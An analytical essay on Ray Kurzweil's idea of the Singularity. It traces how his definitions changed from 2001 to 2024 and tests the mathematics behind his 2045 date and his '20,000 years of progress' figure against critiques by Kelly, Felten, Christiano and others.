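# Kurzweil's Singularity as a steep curve of progress, and why that is a different claim from "the far future is hard to predict"

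## What Kurzweil means by the Singularity

The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean a coming period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects it around 2045. He pictures technological progress as a curve that rises slowly for thousands of years, then steepens until it looks almost vertical to the people living through it. Other writers use the same word for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, or for a point past which nobody can foresee anything. Kurzweil has borrowed from both ideas, which makes his own harder to define.

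Kurzweil studied computer science and literature at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He went on to build music synthesizers and a machine that recognized print in any font and read it aloud, and later worked on language technology at Google, according to MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), an account of a lecture he gave there. His books on the future run from *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, to *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024.

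### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every equal span of time, like a jar that receives ten dollars a week. It grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal span. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of T years stands, after t years, at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

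Kurzweil illustrates this with a parable in *The Six Epochs* (2005), from The Kurzweil Library, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. A lake owner sees lily pads on less than 1 percent of the water, decides it is safe to go on vacation, and returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings were enough, because they multiply the number of pads by 128. The growth rate (the daily increase as a share of existing pads) stayed the same throughout, while the slope (the number of new pads per day) rose with the total.

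On an ordinary chart, where equal heights represent equal amounts, an exponential looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, equal heights represent equal factors, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. An exponential multiplies by the same factor every year, so on this scale it rises by the same height each year and forms a straight line. If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, its value N after t years satisfies log N = log N₀ + (t/T) × log 2, so the slope of the line depends only on the doubling time.

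*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) uses the growth of the early internet as an example. Over two years in the 1980s, the network grew from 20,000 nodes to 80,000, and the public didn't notice. A decade later, it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same amount of time, and the public could hardly miss it. Both increases are fourfold, so they look identical on a logarithmic chart, but on an ordinary chart the later one is a thousand times taller.

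Kurzweil relies most on the price-performance of computing, the amount of computation that a constant sum of money buys. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts the gain since his 2005 book at about 11,200 times per dollar after inflation. That is roughly thirteen and a half doublings in some eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. In 2001 he made a stronger claim, that the growth rate itself rises. He reported that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He calls this double exponential growth. It bends upward even on a logarithmic chart, but like ordinary exponential growth, it has a finite value at every date.

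### The word before Kurzweil

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero because its value grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and division by zero is undefined. Physicists use the word for the center of a black hole, where theory gives an infinite density. Kurzweil's curve is exponential and has no such point, so the term fits it only loosely, as he has explained at length over the years.

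The use of the mathematical term "singularity" for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a 1950s conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Only Ulam's paraphrase survives. Kurzweil quotes the sentence as von Neumann's, leaves out the part about how people live, and finds in it the idea that progress is exponential. Ulam describes progress as accelerating but does not specify whether the acceleration is exponential.

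In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism that could drive such a change. Suppose someone builds a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

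The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge first linked the word "Singularity" to superhuman intelligence in a 1983 magazine article and a 1986 novel. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) defined the event by its cause, the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which would make the old models of the world stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

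Kurzweil took the word from these earlier writers, but his view is closer to von Neumann's than to Vinge's. Vinge has runaway progress begin when a superhuman mind appears, whereas Kurzweil holds that progress has been accelerating since life began and that superhuman minds are a late product of the acceleration. They matter to him because they sustain the acceleration after unaided humans can no longer keep up.

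### Kurzweil's definitions from 2001 to 2024

Kurzweil's essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" first appeared on his website on March 7, 2001, according to its 2004 reprint in a volume on Alan Turing. The title names his thesis that each advance makes the next one easier, so evolution and information technology speed up exponentially. To introduce the Singularity, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year for them would be like a millennium. They would use some of that time to make themselves smarter and faster, and at a million times today's speed, an hour would bring a century of progress. He then defines the Singularity as "technological change so rapid and so profound" that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

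A few paragraphs later, Kurzweil largely withdraws the claim of a rupture. He writes that there is no mathematical discontinuity and that growth rates stay finite, however large. The break exists only from people's current, limited viewpoint, and he underlines "currently" because he expects people to become much smarter as they merge with their technology. He thus already describes this merger in 2001, but as a consequence of the Singularity, and the summary at the head of the reprint also lists it among the implications. He attributes to others the view that nobody today can comprehend the Singularity ("Some would say"), and replies that human powers of abstraction are good enough to make meaningful statements about life after it.

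Kurzweil's best-known definition, on page 7 of the 2005 book, describes a future period in which the pace of technological change is so rapid, "its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Two pages later he writes that before the middle of the century, growth rates will be "so steep as to appear essentially vertical", though still finite, and the changes will seem to break history apart. He adds that this is how it will look from "the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity", meaning people who have not added machine intelligence to their own. On page 24 he calls the Singularity the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, a phrase he carried over from the 2001 essay, and again denies that there is any mathematical break.

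His wording is slightly imprecise here. On a plain exponential the growth rate never changes, so only the slope can become steep, and how steep it looks depends partly on how the chart is drawn. His mention of unenhanced humans makes the meaning clearer. In Kurzweil's questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, published on the book's website, he calls machine intelligence at the human level "just the precursor". The mark of the Singularity is technical progress too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. This is closer to a test than any of his descriptions of vertical curves, and it makes the Singularity depend on the observer, since in the same year, on the same curve, an unenhanced person might be unable to follow progress that an enhanced person found manageable.

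Kurzweil gave nearly the same definition a few months later in *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article in the magazine The Futurist. He describes change "so fast and far-reaching" that it irreversibly alters human existence, and in the next sentence he turns to combining human brain power with machines.

That spring, Kurzweil defended the metaphor against the writer Kevin Kelly, whose essay "The Singularity Is Always Near" had criticized the book's reasoning about exponential growth. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, grants that an exponential is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and he dismisses infinity as beside the point. He compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which no light escapes. Densities at the horizon are finite, but an outside observer can hardly see past it. Physicists can still reason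 about what lies inside, and he argues that people can likewise reason about life after the Singularity even though they can't see it clearly.

Kurzweil also agrees with Kelly that the Singularity is "not a discrete event". Kurzweil says it is distinguished by the curve reaching "transformative levels", and he returns to the example of the growing network, whose growth had the same shape when it interested a few thousand scientists as when it interested the whole world. This is a larger concession than he makes it sound. If the curve has the same shape everywhere, he can single out the 2040s only by how high the curve is by then and a judgment about how high it must be to change the world.

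By 2024 Kurzweil had shifted his emphasis again, and he now begins with the joining of minds and machines. He predicts that nanotechnology will extend the brain with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", that people will gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them, and that their intelligence and consciousness will expand so far that it is hard to comprehend. "This event," he writes, "is what I mean by the Singularity." He repeats that rates of change will not become infinite and that the word is a metaphor, which he chose because it captures "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift" with our present intelligence. He adds that people will nonetheless adapt, because the transition will improve their minds quickly enough.

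Parts of Kurzweil's account have stayed the same for more than twenty years. Growth is always finite, and it only appears to break from the past to a human with an unaided brain. Other parts have changed. The pace of change, which opened the definitions of 2001 and 2005, has become the cause of the Singularity, and merger with machines, once a consequence, has become the Singularity itself. The role of our inability to comprehend it has changed most. In 2001 Kurzweil presented this as other people's opinion. In 2005 he called it "one reason" for the name, and by 2024 it was the only reason he gave.

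None of these versions contradicts the others outright, and they could fit together, with fast progress making it possible for people to merge with machines and merger letting them keep up with fast progress. But if by 2045 machines were doing a century of research every year and nobody had connected a brain to anything, the Singularity would have arrived by the 2005 definition but not by the 2024 one.

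### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge converses in writing and tries to tell the machine from a person. Kurzweil treats passing it as the sign of human-level intelligence. He puts the Singularity in 2045.

The later date comes from a calculation about computing hardware. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs it from the 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil estimates how much computation $1,000 will buy, in calculations per second (cps), and multiplies that by the world's yearly spending on computers in units of $1,000. He expects this spending to reach a trillion dollars, or a billion such units, by 2030. He compares the result with the capacity of all living human brains, which he puts at about 10²⁶ cps, assuming ten billion people at 10¹⁶ cps each.

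| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Capacity added in a year | 10²⁶ cps (low estimate) | 10³⁵ cps |
| Compared with all human brains | about equal | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, when he expects intelligence to have expanded a billionfold. He rejects the early 2030s as the date because he thinks matching human capacity is not yet a profound enough expansion.

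AI Impacts find the choice of threshold unexplained. If factories in the early 2030s produce machines with the capacity of all humanity every year, it is unclear to them why that should not already count as a profound disruption. They suggest that a billionfold might make sense as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should surely have happened. They also note that the calculation compares one year's hardware production with the whole stock of human brains, and that it leaves out software. Kurzweil agrees that software is essential. He expects it to come from reverse-engineering the brain, where he thinks understanding is also growing exponentially. In the 2005 book he predicts effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and computers that pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. AI Impacts doubt that his argument supports such dates. They think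 it supports fast software progress in some sense, but it does not measure that progress in years or compare it with the progress of hardware.

Kurzweil remarked in 2001 that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's capacity would move his dates by only a few years, and the same reasoning applies to the threshold. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. If computing power doubles every eight months, lowering the threshold from a billionfold to a millionfold brings the date forward by less than seven years.

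The 2045 date depends heavily on the doubling time, though. To get from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps between about 2032 and 2045, price-performance has to double thirty times, or once every five months. Kurzweil's website gives a higher starting point, with $1,000 buying a thousand brains' worth of computation, or 10¹⁹ cps, by 2030. Reaching 10²⁶ cps from there takes about twenty-three doublings, one every eight months. Both rates are faster than the yearly doubling he reported in 2005, so the date depends on double exponential growth. At one doubling every sixteen months, the average since 2005 by his own later figure, price-performance would not reach 10²⁶ cps until the 2060s or 2070s, even from his starting points.

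Kurzweil has still kept the 2045 date. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, an American radio program, he described the record of computing as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which is what a constant growth rate looks like. Asked whether the Singularity might come sooner, he replied that he was "sticking with that prediction". He also kept 2029 as his date for a machine passing the Turing test, though he thought it would probably happen sooner.

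He repeated the later date, 2045, in his lecture at MIT in October 2025. MIT reported that he expects molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through the capillaries during the 2030s and connect it to the cloud. He predicts that by 2045, "once we have fully merged with AI", human intelligence will expand a millionfold, and "this is what we call the singularity". In 2005 he gave the same year for a different quantity, the capacity of new machines compared with that of all human brains, which he calculated as a ratio of a billion. That calculation did not involve a link between brains and machines, so it gives no reason to expect the merger in 2045 rather than twenty years earlier or later.

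In September 2026 the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that Kurzweil still stood by his forecasts, with the merger of humans and machines and the millionfold gain in intelligence less than two decades away. Earlier that month he had become an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to link brains to computers without surgery, using inhaled nanoparticles, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

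Kurzweil's most recent statement appears in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), for which the editors collected answers on whether people can and should merge their brains with AI. He replied that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, that this is "a way of us expanding who we are", and that the expansion will be exponential. His answer implies that a person could begin to merge with AI without an implant.

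## What it means for a curve of progress to be steep

Kurzweil's 2001 and 2005 definitions of the Singularity rely on the image of a curve that turns almost vertical. An exponential curve, like that of the lily pads, gets steeper only in the sense that its slope (the rise per year, in the chart's units) increases, while its growth rate stays the same.

### The knee of the curve

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year gains 1 in the first year, 512 in the tenth and 524,288 in the twentieth. The slope of its curve rises, but its growth rate stays at 100 percent a year. Measuring the quantity in thousands instead of ones divides each slope by a thousand and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

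A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 in year 10. On a chart of those ten years, ten centimeters wide and ten high, year 10 is at the top right-hand corner and the curve rises steeply toward it. On a chart of the same size that covers twenty years, the top is 1,048,576, and year 10 is about a tenth of a millimeter above the bottom edge, where it is hard to tell from zero.

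In the 2005 chapter from The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil prints a chart of this kind, with time running from 0 to 10 and a label at the "knee of the curve". He describes the knee as the stage where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and writes that both the capacity of information technology and the paradigm-shift rate (how often fundamental technical approaches give way to new ones) are beginning to reach it. But the position of the knee on an exponential curve depends on how many years the chart covers. Suppose the knee is the point where the curve climbs at 45 degrees on a square chart. For the same quantity, doubling every year, the knee comes shortly after year 7 on a ten-year chart and shortly after year 16 on a twenty-year chart.

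The curve's angle at the right-hand edge also depends on the chart. On a square chart that runs from zero to the final value, the curve ends with a slope of about 0.69 times the number of doublings shown. Ten doublings give an angle of 82 degrees and twenty give 86, however long each doubling takes. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post by the computer scientist Edward Felten on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent a year and doubles in about 70 years. On such a chart, 700 years of that account's growth look the same as ten years of yearly doubling. In the blog's next post, Felten notes that although the account grows exponentially, he will never experience a "wealth explosion".

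### Kelly's "always near" and Kurzweil's threshold

Kevin Kelly built his 2006 objection on this property. If the Singularity is the near-vertical stretch of an exponential on an ordinary chart, he argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, then it turns up wherever the chart happens to end. He calls it a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back over exponential growth, and expects charts in the year 3006 to show it approaching still. (He makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's charts of evolutionary milestones, which raise problems of their own.)

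Kelly later added a set of charts by Philip Winston, whose own post is titled "The Singularity is Always Steep". The first chart shows a curve of progress that goes vertical thirty years from now. When Winston extends the same curve by ten years, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and the curve goes vertical near the new end date instead. The same thing happens when he extends it again. He then plots the curve on a logarithmic scale, where it is a straight line and no date stands out. Kelly concludes that the Singularity is "meaningless".

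When an exponential chart is extended and rescaled to fit, its old peak appears lower, by an amount that depends on the doubling time. If the quantity doubles every year, adding ten years reduces the old peak to about a thousandth of the chart's height. If it doubles every decade, as Kurzweil estimates for the paradigm-shift rate, adding ten years only reduces the peak to half the chart's height, and reducing it to a thousandth takes a century.

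Kelly also overstates his case a little when he writes of an infinite slope at every end point. The slope is finite everywhere, and in fixed units it is larger at later dates. He shows that the wall people think they see on the chart isn't there, but later years still add more nodes, chips or discoveries than earlier ones.

In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil illustrates this difference with the growth of the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet. It went from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million to 80 million, with far greater consequences.

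He is right about the network, and his answer supports the idea that one stretch of an exponential can matter more than another, but the reason is no longer the curve's shape. The difference between 10,000 nodes and 10 million matters because of the number of people in the world, which isn't on the chart. Tens of millions of machines can connect a noticeable share of humanity, which tens of thousands are too few to do. To single out the 2040s in the same way, Kurzweil needs a threshold for technology as a whole, and data on doubling times can't provide one.

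A quantity can change smoothly and still cross a real threshold, as when cooling water freezes at zero degrees. When Kelly republished his essay in 2026, a reader commented that no point on the curve is special as a rate, but that the rules of a system can shift abruptly while the underlying quantity changes continuously. Kelly agreed. He admitted to mixing up such a phase transition with exponential growth, and said that a transition could come any day, long before "the singularity". This position is friendlier to Kurzweil than the essay was, but it ties the threshold even less to the curve, because a record of falling temperatures doesn't show where water will freeze.

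A threshold of effect also assumes that effects keep pace with the curve, which Felten doubts. By his figures, computing power has grown 60 percent a year for about fifty years, doubling every eighteen months, for a total gain of roughly ten-billion-fold. He writes that this has been "a big deal" but has not fundamentally changed human existence. People value computing for what it does for their health and other things they care about, and each further doubling improves those things less. He thinks health has improved at a rate closer to the growth of his savings account than to that of his computer's power.

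Felten's best example is chess. Players and programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time. From the 1980s on, the ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, although both the hardware and the efficiency of the algorithms improved exponentially. Felten asks what would happen if designing better machines were like this. If machine intelligence grew at a rate proportional only to the logarithm of that intelligence, it would grow over a time T roughly as T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line and would not be an explosion.

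The chess record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so a program that gains the same number of points every year improves linearly in points but exponentially in odds. Whether its progress counts as linear or exponential depends on which measure is chosen. Felten's broader point still holds. A ten-billion-fold rise in one quantity doesn't show how much other things have changed, and Kurzweil's threshold has to be a threshold in those other things.

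### The view from a point on the curve

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepts most of Kelly's picture but keeps the word "singularity". In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he writes that humanity is already past the event horizon and that the takeoff has started. But he also writes that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve.

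Altman is right about a plain exponential. If a quantity doubles every year and today's level is 1, the level was about 0.001 ten years ago and will be 1,024 ten years from now. Someone who repeats the calculation in ten years, again setting the current level at 1, will get the same two numbers. Altman also says that the Singularity "happens bit by bit". He observes that people are amazed when a machine can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He asks readers to compare how a forecast of near-human AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually felt.

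Kelly had made the same guess about transitions in general. In his essay, he imagines cavemen around a fire. One of them announces that they are all talking in words, but he can't interest the others.

If Altman and Kelly are right, an enormous change could happen without ever looking like the rupture Kurzweil described in 2001 and 2005. Kurzweil expected that people without machine enhancement would no longer be able to follow the change, while Altman expects that living through it will feel "impressive but manageable".

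But he also writes in the essay that AI may let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, and that the rate of progress would then be "quite different". If the growth rate rises like this, the view ahead gets steeper each year, and the "always" in his sentence is wrong. Such a curve grows faster than an exponential, so the argument that every point looks alike doesn't apply to it.

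### Which curves reach infinity

If x is the quantity and dx/dt is its slope, the growth rate is dx/dt divided by x. That rate is constant for an exponential and rises exponentially for the double exponential that Kurzweil claims for computing. In the simplest form of hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is proportional to x, so it doubles when x doubles. The curves below all start at x = 1 with a growth rate of 1.

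| | Slope | Formula | At t = 0.9 | At t = 1 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = x | x = eᵗ | 2.5 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Double exponential | dx/dt = x(1 + log x) | x = exp(eᵗ − 1) | 4.3 | 5.6 | 190 million |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = x² | x = 1/(1 − t) | 10 | infinite | no value |

Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, t = 1. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before that date, so it doubles by t = 0.5, again by 0.75, and again by 0.875, with infinitely many doublings before t = 1. The double exponential soon becomes extremely large, but it is finite at every date.

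The roboticist Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that a small change to a growth formula can determine whether it reaches infinity at a finite time. If the slope is x raised to any power above 1, it does. With a power of 1.01, this happens at t = 100. The double exponential, whose slope is x(1 + log x), never reaches infinity at a finite time, but squaring the bracket makes it do so at t = 1.

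Kurzweil puts computing on the finite side of this border. In his 2001 essay, he assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to all the computation people do, which is power per dollar times the dollars they spend. With constant spending, this feedback makes computing power per dollar grow exponentially. Kurzweil then lets spending grow exponentially on its own, which makes the growth rate rise.

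Kurzweil's printed solution is wrong. It has time squared in the exponent, so the growth rate increases only linearly. His assumptions, solved correctly, do give a double exponential, as does the separate formula he fits to twentieth-century machines. By that formula, computing per dollar doubled every 4.1 years in 1900 and every 1.2 years in 2000, and will double about every eight months in 2045 and every four months in 2100. The doubling time never reaches zero, and nothing unusual happens to it in 2045. If he had assumed that spending rises in proportion to computing power itself, the slope would have been proportional to x², which would have produced a literal singularity.

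Kurzweil does sometimes invoke a mathematical singularity. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he suggests that if intelligence could spread into other universes, it would be "capable of exceeding any specific finite level", and says that this is what a mathematical singularity does. But an exponential also exceeds every finite level eventually, and so does a rising straight line. The function 1/(1 − t) differs from both because it exceeds every finite level before a fixed date, t = 1.

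Felten sees no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, which would require growth so fast that the doubling time shrinks to zero. He knows of "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" that grows faster than exponentially over time, and he says that even most faster-than-exponential growth would not produce a singularity.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments under Felten's post. World output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, he wrote, but almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over longer periods. Population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, later at 0.01 percent, then 0.1 percent, then 1 percent, so its doubling time fell from about 69,000 years to about 70. He notes that simple economic models produce this pattern when growth generates the means of further growth.

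Population is also the best-known case of a forecast with an infinity in it. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal Science, fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of estimates and found that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The exact date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the formula had an error of five and a half years either way, as the population biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The curve itself was serious, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that it matched the real numbers until the 1990s, about three decades after publication. It also predicted that the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, but this did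 not happen, and the date has passed.

Christiano has the stronger argument about history, since growth has been faster than exponential over very long stretches. Felten has the stronger argument about infinity, which Christiano didn't dispute. A formula that reaches infinity on a given date must fail before that date, and we can't tell when from how well it fits the past. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a blog post that extrapolates several measures of AI, uses a hyperbola because an exponential would never reach infinity. The infinity in its result comes from that choice of curve, so it isn't evidence of anything.

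### Measures of steepness that don't depend on the chart

Christiano offered a better question than whether growth becomes infinite, which is whether it has room to reach 10 percent a year, or 100 percent. Growth rates can't rise indefinitely, he wrote, because technology and resources have limits, but he thought most people would count a large increase as a singularity. At 10 percent an economy doubles about every seven years, and at 100 percent it doubles every year. Felten's example of an ordinary economy grows at 3 percent and doubles every 23 years.

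Defining "steep" as a growth rate above some threshold, such as 10 percent a year, gives the word a fixed meaning, because a growth rate doesn't depend on how the chart is drawn or whether output is counted in dollars or thousands of dollars. It also makes Kurzweil's Singularity a stronger claim, because growth rates would have to rise. An exponential that grows at 3 percent a year today will always grow at 3 percent, so it will never cross a 10 percent threshold, however high the curve gets. The threshold also has to apply to something broad, like the whole economy, because computing per dollar passed 10 percent annual growth long ago and, if Felten is right, human existence stayed recognizable.

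Another fixed yardstick is the length of a human life. Kurzweil uses it briefly in 2005, when he writes that a generation of technology once lasted longer than a human generation and now lasts only a few years. His formula implies that computing per dollar improves about 140-fold over the twenty-five years from 1900 and about 20 million-fold over the twenty-five years from 2000. The later generation sees faster change however the curve is drawn. With a constant doubling time, every generation would see the same factor of improvement.

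The yardstick closest to Kurzweil's concern is the time people need to adapt. They fall behind when the next major shift arrives before they have absorbed the last one. Suppose major shifts came ten years apart in 2000, about as long as Kurzweil says the web took to go from its beginnings to mass adoption, and that this interval halves every decade. If people need two and a half years to absorb a shift, they start to fall behind in 2020. If they need seven and a half months, they start to fall behind in 2040, so a fourfold difference in estimates of adaptation time moves the date by twenty years.

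That result is much less precise than the one Kurzweil gets from hardware. Computing per dollar doubles so quickly that even a thousandfold error in the threshold moves the hardware date by only a few years, whereas he estimates that the pace of change doubles only once a decade. The date of the Singularity therefore becomes less exact as its definition gets closer to what people experience.

Adaptation is also hard to separate from the technology, because people don't have to adapt to a tool they haven't taken up yet. Altman wrote in 2025 that people can adapt to almost anything. A year later he was struck by how little they had needed to. He told a podcast in August 2026 that he had expected rapid disruption after GPT-4, that "the economy just has so much inertia", and that the industry had been too ambitious about timelines, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not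 had its iPhone moment*. He welcomed the inertia because it should make the transition smoother. If habits and institutions determine how fast inventions reach people, the curve of inventions can become very steep while daily life changes much more slowly.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure about steepness is his estimate that the twenty-first century will contain roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade, so a calendar year contains two of these years of progress by 2010, four by 2020, and 1,024 by 2100.

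To find the total, one adds up a rate that rises continuously. After t years it is 2^(t/10), and the sum over a century is

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil's figure is more than a third higher. One gets it by treating each decade as if its final rate had applied throughout. The 2000s then count as ten years at double speed, or 20 years of progress, the 2010s count as 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the 2090s, for a total of 20,460. The Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of a talk he gave, puts the change at 10,000 years in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100, which fits the same method.

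| | Continuous sum | Each decade at its closing rate | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 21st century | 14,800 years | 20,460 years | 20,000 years |
| Progress in its first 90 years | 7,400 years | 10,220 years | 10,000 years |
| Progress in the 20th century | 14 years | 20 years | about 20 years |
| Time needed for a century of progress | 30 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| Time needed for 20 years of progress | 12.5 years | 10 years | 14 years |

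The last row doesn't fit the method Kurzweil used for his other figures. He writes that the world will make another twenty years of progress by 2014 and the same again in the following seven years. His usual method would give ten years and then five. The correct calculation, the continuous sum, gives twelve and a half years and then between six and seven, which is closer to what he wrote.

None of this weakens the claim much. His thousandfold ratio between the centuries stays the same, because the closing-rate method inflates both totals by the same 39 percent. The assumed doubling time matters far more. If the rate of progress doubles every twelve years instead of every ten, the continuous total for the century falls from 14,800 years to about 5,600. If it doubles every eight years, the total rises to about 67,000, and if it doubles every twenty, the total is only about 900. Kurzweil's figure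 of 20,000 years therefore shows only that the total is large, unless he knows the doubling time to within a year or two, and he gives it as approximate.

The calculation is also awkward for Kurzweil's Singularity, because 2045 falls in the part of the curve that looks flat on a chart of the whole century. Half of the century's progress comes in its last decade, while the first forty-five years contribute about 310 of the 14,800 years of progress, or 2 percent. Even so, progress in 2045 runs at about 23 times the rate of 2000. People may well be unable to follow twenty-three years of progress in one year, but judging that requires knowing what a year of progress consists of.

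## What the curve measures, and whether it is getting steeper

Kurzweil measures a century's progress in years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, but this unit works only if someone can say how much progress was made in that year. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, divides a claim about a singularity into three parts: a quantity, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a prediction that the acceleration will lead to a break in history. Thorstad takes the quantity to be the general intelligence of machines. Kurzweil moves between at least five quantities, and often uses good data on one in place of missing data on another.

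The choice of measure can determine whether progress accelerates at all. Rescaling a quantity doesn't change its growth rate, but squaring it or taking its logarithm does. Halving the width of a transistor fits four times as many on a chip, so if width halves every four years, density doubles every two. Both changes are exponential, but the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows only linearly. Suppose computing power doubles every year and each doubling adds one point to the accuracy of a weather forecast. Computing power then grows by 100 percent every year, while accuracy gains one point a year, which is 10 percent growth when the score is 10 and only 1 percent when it is 100.

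Measurements of a forecaster's computer and of its forecasts describe the same history, but they don't determine which should count as "progress". Someone has to choose the unit by asking what the technology is for.

### The quantities Kurzweil offers

| Quantity | Who measures it, and how | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of computing | Kurzweil, economists and research groups, from the prices and speeds of real machines | High; whether it rises depends on the period |
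| Paradigm-shift rate | Kurzweil, from adoption times and lists of milestones | Doubles every decade, by his estimate |
| Order and complexity | Nobody, on any common scale | Unknown |
| Knowledge | Nobody directly; patents and lists of inventions serve as substitutes | Depends on the substitute |
| Size of the economy | Statistical offices, in inflation-adjusted money | Roughly constant since 1950 |

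Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose, and measures it by how well the information fits. By that definition a sharper eye has more order than a blurry one. But the definition gives no way to compare an eye with a steam engine, because their purposes differ, and a claim that order doubles needs a scale that covers both. Complexity has several technical definitions, but none of them yields a figure for the complexity of a whole civilization in 1900 and in 2000. Kurzweil's 2001 model ties knowledge to computing power per dollar by assumption, so he can't use the growth of knowledge as separate evidence.

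The paradigm-shift rate comes closest to what people mean by the pace of change, and some of its evidence consists of real measurements. In the 2005 book Kurzweil gives the time that inventions took to reach a quarter of the American population: 35 years for the telephone, 26 for television, 16 for the personal computer and 7 for the Web. Adoption clearly got faster. But if one dates the telephone to 1876 and the Web to 1991, the delay shrank fivefold in 115 years, which means that it halved about every fifty years. From television (1926) to the Web it halved about every thirty-four. Kurzweil's doubling every decade is several times faster than either, so these adoption times can't be what supports it. (His lists of historical milestones have to carry the rest, and they bring problems of their own.)

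Adoption times also reflect several factors at once. The Web spread over existing telephone lines to computers that people already owned, whereas the telephone company had to string its wires first. A short adoption time may show that a product needed little new equipment.

That leaves computing and the economy as the quantities with long, independent records.

### Computing per dollar

Kurzweil plots the best price-performance achieved at each date from 1939 to 2023, in computations per second per constant 2023 dollar. The points rise in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. He starts with programmable computers to keep the machines comparable, and adds that approximate figures for electromechanical devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s.

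That constant growth rate is less than he claimed in 2001. By the formula he fitted then, computing per dollar should have doubled about eighteen times between 2005 and 2023, a gain of roughly 200,000-fold. His own figure for the gain is 11,200-fold, about a twentieth of that. By his numbers, computing per dollar took longer to double after 2005 than it did around 2001.

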